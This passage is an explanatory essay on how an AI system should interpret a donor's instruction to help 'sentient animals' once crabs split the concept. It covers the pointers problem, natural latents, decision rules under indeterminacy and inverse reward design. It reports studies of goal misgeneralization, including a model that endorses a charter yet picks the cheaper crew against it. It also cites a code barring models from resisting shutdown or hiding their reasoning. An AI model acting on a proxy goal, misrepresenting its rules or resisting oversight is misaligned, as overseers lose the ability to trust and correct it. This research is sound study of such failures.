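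Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the positive task of extending a concept well when its features no longer occur together. He imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Honour has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity, rank and several other things. Telling Homer to use a modern concept wouldn't help, because modern concepts will split too, and happiness may be next. Armstrong would rather find good ways of handling one such change at a time than wait for a perfect theory of value. This is sensible for the fund, which has to decide about crabs, not every possible mind.

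### Values that belong to someone else's model

The programmers wrote the diamond goal themselves. A system that learns its goal from a donor has a further difficulty, because what she values is part of her own model of the world. John Wentworth called this the pointers problem. He holds that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models. A latent variable is something a model includes to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Sentience is one, since a donor sees a dog limp and infers that it is in pain. *The pointers problem distilled* gives the central question as what, if anything, in the environment or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in the first model. Asking people which outcomes they prefer doesn't answer this, because a system that relied on their answers could do just as well by hiding suffering as by preventing it.

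Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem*, which clarifies Wentworth's post of the same name, uses the example of depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. If people couldn't understand the psychologists' model and an AI system used only that model, the system might be able to treat the linked problems better than any doctor, but its model would contain nothing called depression for it to cure. The system shouldn't just convince people that they are well, and it would treat their problems badly if it went back to their simpler model.

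Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that a system should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one it can find. He would have the system use whatever models the person would accept as tracking what she cares about. You could believe that a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for her theory of depression was a better judge of your depression than you are. The donor could likewise trust the system about which animals have A. But Demski thinks it is up to people to decide what makes one model of a latent variable more accurate than another, because the variable may not exist independently of their models. The donor had no view on whether it was better to track A or B, so the system can't apply Demski's standard until she forms one.

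Predicting the view she will form isn't always enough either. Demski describes someone who justifies honesty, diligence and much else by the need to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, she could rebuild her values in several ways, like the believer who stops believing in God. A system might correctly predict which way she would choose, but if she wouldn't trust her own first reaction, the system has no reason to treat it as her considered view.

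### When a counterpart must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent can be certain that its latent variable has a counterpart in another agent's model. Alice and Bob both observe two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each uses a latent variable to explain how they are related. The theorem assumes two conditions:

- *Agreement on observables:* Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
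- *Mediation:* each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Someone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observation from the other.

Alice can then guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also meets a third condition:

- *Redundancy:* *X*₁ alone is enough to work out its value, and so is *X*₂ alone.

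Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any one region, and once we know it, knowing the exact motions in one region doesn't help us predict those in a distant region.

The proof has two parts. If each observation reveals Alice's variable, then her variable is part of the information the two observations share. Bob's variable must account for all of that shared information, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since someone who already knows *X*₁ can't learn more about it from *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so *X*₁ must determine her variable, and by the same argument so must *X*₂.

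The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. From the second batch, we can infer what she noted almost perfectly, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that if we knew the coin's bias, we could infer what she noted with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

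For the fund, let *X*₁ be a record of what an animal does on Monday and *X*₂ a record of what it does on Tuesday. Assume that either day is long enough to show whether the animal guards an injury and whether it attends to its sensations. Among people, dogs, hens and stones, "sentient" is a natural latent, because either record reveals it and it explains what the two have in common. Anyone who fully explains those records must therefore have a counterpart for it. The scientists do, but A, B and the pair all qualify, since they never come apart in that group. (Newton's "mass" had two counterparts in much the same way.)

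Once we add crabs, "has A" no longer accounts for everything the two records share. Among animals with A, Monday's signs of B still help us predict Tuesday's. "Has B" fails too, because among things without B, Monday's signs of A help us predict Tuesday's. The natural latent now consists of both whether the animal has A and whether it has B.

When the conditions fail, Alice loses her guarantee, although her variable may still have a counterpart. The donors have lost that guarantee for "sentient". The theorem still helps them with A and B, because each day's record reveals both, so any complete explanation of the records has to determine them. The donors can therefore learn exactly what the scientists mean by each, and be confident that later scientists will be able to recover both. They would still have to say which of the two they want to protect.

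### Learning from examples that fit two rules

The formula with *w* applies in practice whenever a system's training examples fit more than one rule. In an early case, researchers trained agents to play the video game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent designed for concept extrapolation could pass this test without any new reward information. More recently, researchers have studied what determines which rule a system learns.

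Good performance on familiar cases doesn't show whether a system has learned the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates game levels where pursuing a similar "proxy" goal also achieves the true goal from "distinguishing levels", where it doesn't. In two of its three games, agents did well on the first kind of level whatever the training method and mix of levels. On the distinguishing levels, agents that failed at the true goal were often still competent at the proxy. By the same reasoning, the donors could learn nothing from a perfect record with dogs and stones about what their system will do with crabs.

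Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small neural networks to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Two rules fit all the training strings. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The second also requires the brackets to nest properly, with each closing bracket matching an earlier opening one. Every properly nested string has equal numbers of each, just as every animal with B has A.

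| String | Equal numbers | Nested | Used in training | Parallel in the grant case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as valid | Dog |
|) | No | No | Yes, as invalid | Stone |
| ))(( | Yes | No | No | Crab |

All the networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On 1,000 strings of the third type, one group of networks accepted nearly all of them and another rejected most. A small third group classified these strings by their first bracket, a rule that wouldn't have worked on the training strings. So most of the networks had settled near *w* = 1 or *w* = 0 in the formula, rather than on a mix of the two rules.

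The number of layers in the network, a setting that keeps its internal numbers small, and the random starting point all affected which rule it learned. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three could learn either rule. The fund's developer could therefore unknowingly determine what happens to the crabs by adding a layer. Li and colleagues found that a network's internal patterns on ordinary strings usually predicted which rule it would follow on the strange ones. Checking those patterns could give a warning, but the researchers already knew which two rules to look for.

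More varied examples can help even if none of them separates the rules. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that could succeed in training either by learning a rule or by memorising which symbols usually played which role. The researchers then reversed the roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed if memorising had always worked in training. Models trained with a larger vocabulary still followed the rule, presumably because there was too much to memorise. Variety favours a general rule over a list of associations, but this doesn't help the fund, because A and B are both general rules.

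Written descriptions can determine which of two rules a model follows when both fit the same examples, at least for a while. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ranks crews by factors such as how few runs they have had and never mentions cost. They trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

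The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Those few decisive examples outweighed the 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of description in the documents. When the researchers asked about the charter in conversation, the first copy still endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

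These results come from an invented setting, mostly with one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods. Still, they show a plausible way for the fund to go wrong. Suppose the donors' letters express concern for any animal that struggles to escape injury, and the system has learned from thousands of past grants for mammals and birds. If 2% of the past decisions were refusals to help crabs, perhaps because the applications arrived late, the system could learn to ignore crabs while still endorsing the letters. The description reading and the example reading would then conflict, and the system would follow the examples for no good reason.

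Descriptions are also a poor guide to how training on one value affects others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on 49 of them one at a time, and measured how far each model moved towards or away from the rest. Similarity between the values' descriptions hardly predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values predicted them better, at 0.45, but still well short of the 0.89 that the measure could have reached. A developer who reads "reduce the suffering of sentient animals" therefore can't tell from the wording how training on it will change a model's treatment of crabs. She would have to test the model on crabs, and before anyone had told A from B she would have had little reason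 to think of doing so.

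## What to do while the question is open

Once scientists have told A from B, the developer can test the system on crabs, but a test shows only what the system would do with the money. Suppose this year's grant has to go out by Friday and the donor hasn't answered the letters sent to her. The system can fund help for the hens, fund help for the crabs, split the money between them, or keep it and leave both groups without help for another year. How it should choose depends partly on why it doesn't know whether "sentient" covers crabs.

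### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

If the donor once wrote down exactly what she meant by "sentient" in a note the system can't see, then one reading is right and the system is uncertain which. It can estimate the chance that her definition includes crabs, and anyone with access to the note can check. If there is no note, and nothing the donor ever thought or did favours A over B, then no fact makes either reading right. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, and on Field's account Newton's "mass" is an example.

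The grant case may contain both. Scientists disagree about whether A alone makes an injury feel like anything, and presumably one side is right. If the donor cares only about feeling, that is the only open question, and the system can give it a probability as it would any other scientific question. But she may never have considered whether a drive to end injury would be enough in an animal that can't notice the injury. Then there may be no fact about what she meant, however much the scientists learn.

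Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how to act in such a case. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine that will alter him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. If he invests about $100 that he would otherwise spend on a last party, Omega will receive thousands of dollars. Williams assigns −100 to a life that ends at the machine, and adds 100 for further years of life, 100 for riches and 10 for the party.

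| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

A different machine might give Alpha a 50% chance of coming out unharmed and otherwise replace him with someone else. He could then average each row, which gives 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. With the original machine, Williams finds no rule for combining the columns. Alpha may know exactly what will happen to every particle in his body, so he isn't missing a fact to which he could assign a probability.

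Williams represents Alpha's state of mind with "sharpenings", which are acceptable ways of settling every borderline question at once. On some of them Alpha certainly survives, and on the others he certainly doesn't. The share of sharpenings on which he survives behaves mathematically like a probability, so we could multiply payoffs by it. Someone who did so would invest whenever the prize was large enough. Williams thinks this pattern is best understood as treating truth as a matter of degree, so that "Alpha survives" could be half true. Anyone who rejects that view of truth has a reason not to average the columns.

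An indeterminate claim can sometimes have an ordinary probability. Williams imagines a word, "hails", that is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". You can still be exactly 50% confident that a fair coin will land hails, because you would be on either reading. The two readings of "sentient", however, call for different levels of confidence. On one, the system should be sure that crabs are sentient, and on the other it should be sure that they aren't.

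Philosophers have not settled this question. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys three kinds of approach to moral decisions of this sort and thinks it is too early to tell which is right.

### One grant and three rules

Suppose the same money could help either 1,000 hens or 10,000 crabs, and the number of animals helped is proportional to the money spent. Each animal helped counts as 1 if it is sentient and 0 if it isn't. If A is enough for sentience, the hen project is worth 1,000 and the crab project 10,000. If sentience requires B, the hen project is still worth 1,000 but the crab project is worth 0. Regret is the difference between the value of an allocation and that of the best possible allocation under the same reading of "sentience".

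| Allocation | Value if A is enough | Value if B is necessary | Regret if A is enough | Regret if B is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to hens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Half to each | 5,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 90% to crabs | 9,100 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| All to crabs | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises expected value gives each reading a weight. If "A is enough" has weight *p*, the crab project has an expected value of 10,000*p*, which is more than the hen project's 1,000 whenever *p* is above 0.1. Even at 0.2, the system spends all the money on crabs, because each dollar spent on them has twice the expected value of a dollar spent on hens.

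A system that chooses the best worst case needs no weights. If it funds the hens, the worst outcome is 1,000, and every dollar it moves to the crabs lowers that figure. So it gives the hens everything, and would do so even if the other project reached ten million crabs, because the rule ignores how much the crabs could gain. Williams makes a similar complaint about an Alpha who refuses the broker at any price, since that Alpha is in effect treating indeterminate survival as death.

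The third rule minimises the greatest regret. If a share *x* of the money goes to crabs, the regret is 9,000(1 − *x*) if A is enough and 1,000*x* if B is necessary. Both equal 900 at *x* = 0.9, and any other split makes one of them larger. This rule doesn't need weights either, but its answer does depend on the number of crabs. If the crab project reaches *n* times as many animals as the hen project, it gets (*n* − 1)/*n* of the money, which is half when *n* is 2 and 98% when *n* is 50.

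The rules lead to different choices because the crab project has a large possible gain and a small possible loss. Calculating expected value requires comparing their sizes and deciding how much weight each reading deserves. The worst-case rule depends only on the loss, while the regret rule also counts a missed gain as a loss.

Weights are unproblematic if a note in the drawer records what the donor meant. If her meaning is indeterminate, it's unclear what a weight of 0.3 would estimate. The number could instead express how much helping a crab is worth relative to helping a hen. A donor who had decided on 0.3 would value the crab project at 3,000, and a system that gave "A is enough" a weight of 0.3 would get the same figure. But the system would then be deciding how much a crab counts, and that is the donor's decision.

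The calculation also assumes that a hen counts equally on both readings, but neither the biology nor the instruction settles how much it should count on one relative to the other. Someone who thinks sentience requires B might hold that noticing a pain is what makes it terrible, and so give a hen's injury ten times the importance it has on the other reading. The hen project would then be worth 10,000 if B is necessary, and *p* would have to exceed about 0.53 for the crab project to be the better choice.

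Williams's own rules forbid the 90% split. He accepts a dominance principle, on which an action is impermissible if no sharpening makes it the best available. The split is best on neither reading. If A is enough, moving the last tenth of the money to the crabs would gain 900, and if B is necessary, moving the other nine tenths to the hens would also gain 900. Many theorists of imprecise belief would also let the system consider every weight between 0 and 1. The split would then be allowed, because all splits tie at a weight of exactly 0.1, but Williams thinks that adding these intermediate weights would be ad hoc when the problem comes from indeterminacy.

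The ban seems too strong for a fund. A donor who splits her money between hens and crabs may fully understand both readings and still want to avoid a large failure on either.

A rule called Caprice lets the system choose any action that is best on some sharpening, so it could give everything to the hens or everything to the crabs. Williams prefers a stricter rule, Randomize, under which the system chooses at random, and the chance of each action matches the share of sharpenings on which it is best. With A and B as the only candidates, the crabs have an even chance. If we add the pair as a third candidate, their chance falls to one in three, though nothing about crabs or the donor has changed.

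A system that chooses at random each year might also build tanks for the crabs one year and sell them at a loss the next to buy perches for the hens, which is wasteful on both readings. Williams discusses two remedies. The system could stay undecided but keep a record of its past choices, so that later ones don't conflict with them. Or it could arbitrarily settle on one reading the first time it has to act. A judge may have the authority to settle an unclear law that way, but the fund's system would be redefining the donor's word, so keeping a record is safer.

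### If the word might refer to nothing

An emptying adds a column to the table in which no animal is sentient and both projects are worth nothing. This doesn't change the choice between hens and crabs under either rule. Expected value still favours the crabs if "A is enough" has more than a ninth of the weight of "B is necessary", and the regret rule gives the same result as before because neither choice carries any regret in the new column.

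The worst-case rule no longer favors either project, since both now have a worst case of zero. It does worse still if the donor also cares a little about something that doesn't depend on sentience. Suppose she values repairing a footpath as much as helping 50 sentient hens. The footpath is worth 50 in every column, so under the rule she would spend the whole grant on it, even if hardly anyone thinks sentience is unreal. Under expected value, the footpath could win only if the emptying had a weight above 95%.

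A strong objection to using the worst-case rule for this kind of question is that philosophers can nearly always construct a reading on which a given project achieves nothing. A system that took every such reading seriously would pass over ambitious projects for small ones whose benefits are hard to dispute, such as repairing footpaths.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

Some AI researchers have designed systems that allow for uncertainty about what a stated goal means. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that people write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it leads to good behaviour in those situations. In other situations, such as a new type of terrain, the same reward may lead to behaviour nobody wanted. They therefore treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants and infer the intended reward from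 it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a reward for a self-driving car whose designers were thinking of clear weather.

The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(*R* | *S*, *M*) ∝ P(*S* | *R*, *M*) × P(*R*)

*R* is a possible intended reward, *S* is the stated one, *M* is the setting the designer had in mind, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(*R*) is how plausible *R* was beforehand. P(*S* | *R*, *M*) is the chance that someone who wanted *R* would have written *S* for *M*. This chance is high if *S* makes the system behave well in *M*, as judged by *R*.

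For the fund, *S* is "reduce the suffering of sentient animals" and *M* is a world in which A and B always seemed to go together. A donor who wanted to help every animal with A would have been as likely to write that sentence as one who wanted to help only animals with B, because it led to the same grants either way. The system should therefore be as unsure which reading is right after seeing the instruction as it was before.

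A different setting would have made the same words informative. Imagine that the donor knew about the crabs when she wrote. Suppose that donors who want crabs helped write "sentient animals" 90% of the time, while donors who don't usually write "mammals and birds" and choose "sentient animals" only 30% of the time. If both kinds of donor were equally common, the chance that she wanted crabs helped is now

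0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

The system should find out which cases the donor was considering when she wrote her instruction. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* proposes that designers write a separate reward for each environment and that the system then combine them. Writing separate instructions for a farm and a harbour would probably have led the donor to consider crabs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning, and their results suggest that this reduces harmful side effects. This makes sense for a robot that meets unfamiliar ground, since it can usually go round it. But if the fund's system avoids the crabs because they are unfamiliar, they get no help, which may be the harm the donor wanted to prevent.

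*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also assumes a true reward "which the designer knows implicitly", an assumption that may not hold in the grant case. It holds for the note in the drawer, and for a donor who has never put her views into words but would recognise them. If she has no view about A without B, the system would be estimating something that doesn't exist. It would give even odds whether she had an unstated view or none at all, so it needs separate evidence to distinguish the two, such as whether her past choices ever depended on the difference.

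### Precaution for animals that may be sentient

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes a way to act without first deciding what sentience is. Birch suggests replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" A sentience candidate is a creature or system that has a realistic chance of being sentient and that we know enough about to identify what might harm it and design precautions. An investigation priority doesn't meet that standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people's treatment of it may call for precautions if it became one.

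The basic duty in this framework is to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, either intentionally or recklessly. Suffering isn't gratuitous if it happens during a defensible activity despite proportionate efforts to prevent it. Informed public deliberation should determine which efforts are proportionate, since scientists have no special authority over how much a society should give up to avoid a risk.

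Suppose the hen project buys feed made from crabs that a supplier kills by slow boiling. A system that had settled on B would treat this as acceptable. On Birch's approach, crabs are candidates for sentience, so if a quicker method of killing them would add 1% to the price of the feed, the project should pay for it. If it would double the price and leave half the hens without help, people could reasonably disagree. People can reach these conclusions without giving crabs a probability of sentience, though someone has to judge that the chance is realistic.

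The framework is less useful for deciding the grant itself, because it is mainly about the harm people cause, and a fund that gives its money to hens hasn't harmed any crabs. Being told to "be cautious" doesn't settle which project to prefer either. Tomasz Zuradzki, in a commentary on Birch's book, asks for kinds of risk aversion to be distinguished more clearly, because they have different implications for policy. A fund averse to waste would favour the hens, while one averse to overlooking victims would favour the crabs. Zuradzki also thinks that the priority Birch gives to avoiding missed sentience needs a justification that varies with the area. That seems right, since wrongly including crabs could add slightly to a feed bill or cost the hens their entire grant.

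Birch designed the framework for disagreement about the nature of sentience, but it could be adapted to indeterminacy. The fund could treat something as a candidate whenever some reasonable reading of the donor's word includes it, which would admit crabs but exclude clocks.

### Acting before the donor answers

Some of the system's decisions don't depend on the reading. If two hen projects cost the same, the one that helps twice as many hens is better on either mechanism. A project that makes harbour water cleaner for fish and crabs is at least as good as one that does so only for the fish. The system can act on such comparisons straight away. But it would be a mistake to make it a rule to fund only projects that every reading approves of, because, as under Field's rule, that amounts to choosing B.

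Avoiding irreversible steps is also good advice, provided that the system recognizes that inaction can be irreversible too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes the same point about the arrival of powerful AI, saying that humanity needn't get everything right but has to avoid mistakes it can't recover from. The fund could pay for the hens for one year instead of signing a ten-year contract. If the crab project would close without support, a small grant could keep it running until the donor replies. Keeping the whole sum in the bank is reversible for the fund, but not for an animal that spends the year injured.

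Whether to wait for the donor's answer depends partly on expected value. The system can sensibly assign a probability to what she will say, even if there is no fact about what she meant, because her answer is a future event. Suppose she is as likely to say that crabs count fully as that they don't count at all. If the system acts now, its best choice is to fund the crabs, with an expected value of 5,000. If it waits, it will fund the crabs if she says they count and the hens if she says they don't, which averages 5,500. Waiting is therefore worth it if the delay loses less than about 9% of the benefit.

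Asking the donor a question works best when she already has a view. Someone who has always refused to let anyone boil a lobster in her kitchen can probably answer in a sentence. But if a donor's concept has broken and the system asks her "Are crabs sentient?" or "Did you mean A or B?", she has no existing answer to give. She may make one up on the spot, perhaps based on whichever mechanism the message described first, and the system would then record it as what she had meant all along.

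The system should tell her that the word "sentient" no longer settles the matter and ask her to decide. A good question leaves out that word and gives her the facts she needs, including what scientists don't know. It might read: "Crabs try to end an injury, but they have no awareness of their own sensations. Nobody knows whether an injury feels like anything to them. The grant can help 1,000 hens or 10,000 crabs. How many crabs would we have to help for you to prefer that to helping one hen, or would no number be enough?" If she says five, helping 10,000 crabs is worth as much to her as helping 2,000 hens, so the grant should go to the crabs. If she says twenty, it is worth as much as helping 500 hens, so the grant should go to the hens.

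If she finds even this too hard, the system could ask whether she would rather risk leaving 10,000 victims without help or spending the grant on animals that have nothing at stake. Her answer would help it choose between the decision rules. It should also tell her what it will do if she doesn't reply by Friday, and let her answer "divide it" or "I don't know yet".

Asking the donor may only hand her the problem, but she can resolve it by making up her mind, which the system has no authority to do for her. She may discover that she cares both about an animal's struggle to escape injury and about what the animal notices, and that these concerns now favor different projects. Williams argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that choosing between conflicting values is itself choosing under indeterminacy. If so, the donor has no more facts to go on than the system had.

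### What published rules tell AI systems to do

Some of the rules that AI companies have begun to publish for their models cover unclear instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) lists the risk that a model acting on its own may pursue the wrong objective because it misunderstood the task. The example is a user who asks for help cleaning up a computer desktop and loses every file on it. The model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline from an earlier version that also tells the model to state its assumptions.

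In the desktop example, the user knew she wanted the icons tidied, and a question would have brought that out at once. The advice to ask therefore works when the model is uncertain about what the user wants, but it doesn't help a model decide what to ask when the user has nothing definite in mind. The advice about assumptions carries over better. A system that followed it would notice that choosing the more effective of two hen projects depends on no contested assumption, while leaving out the crabs depends on reading "sentient" as B. It could report this to the donor, who would then at least know that somebody had made a choice.

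Microsoft published a draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page code is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the models Microsoft develops from 2027. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

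Those two prohibitions would help the fund's donor after the system had picked a reading. She could see from its reasoning that it had taken "sentient" to require B, and stop the payment to the hen project if she disagreed. The prohibitions wouldn't help the system pick a reading, and they protect the crabs only if she looks at the reasoning before the money has gone. OpenAI's rule applies earlier, since it has the model look for doubtful assumptions before it acts. A system could follow both companies' rules by telling the donor on Monday which assumption the grant depends on and giving her until Friday to object.
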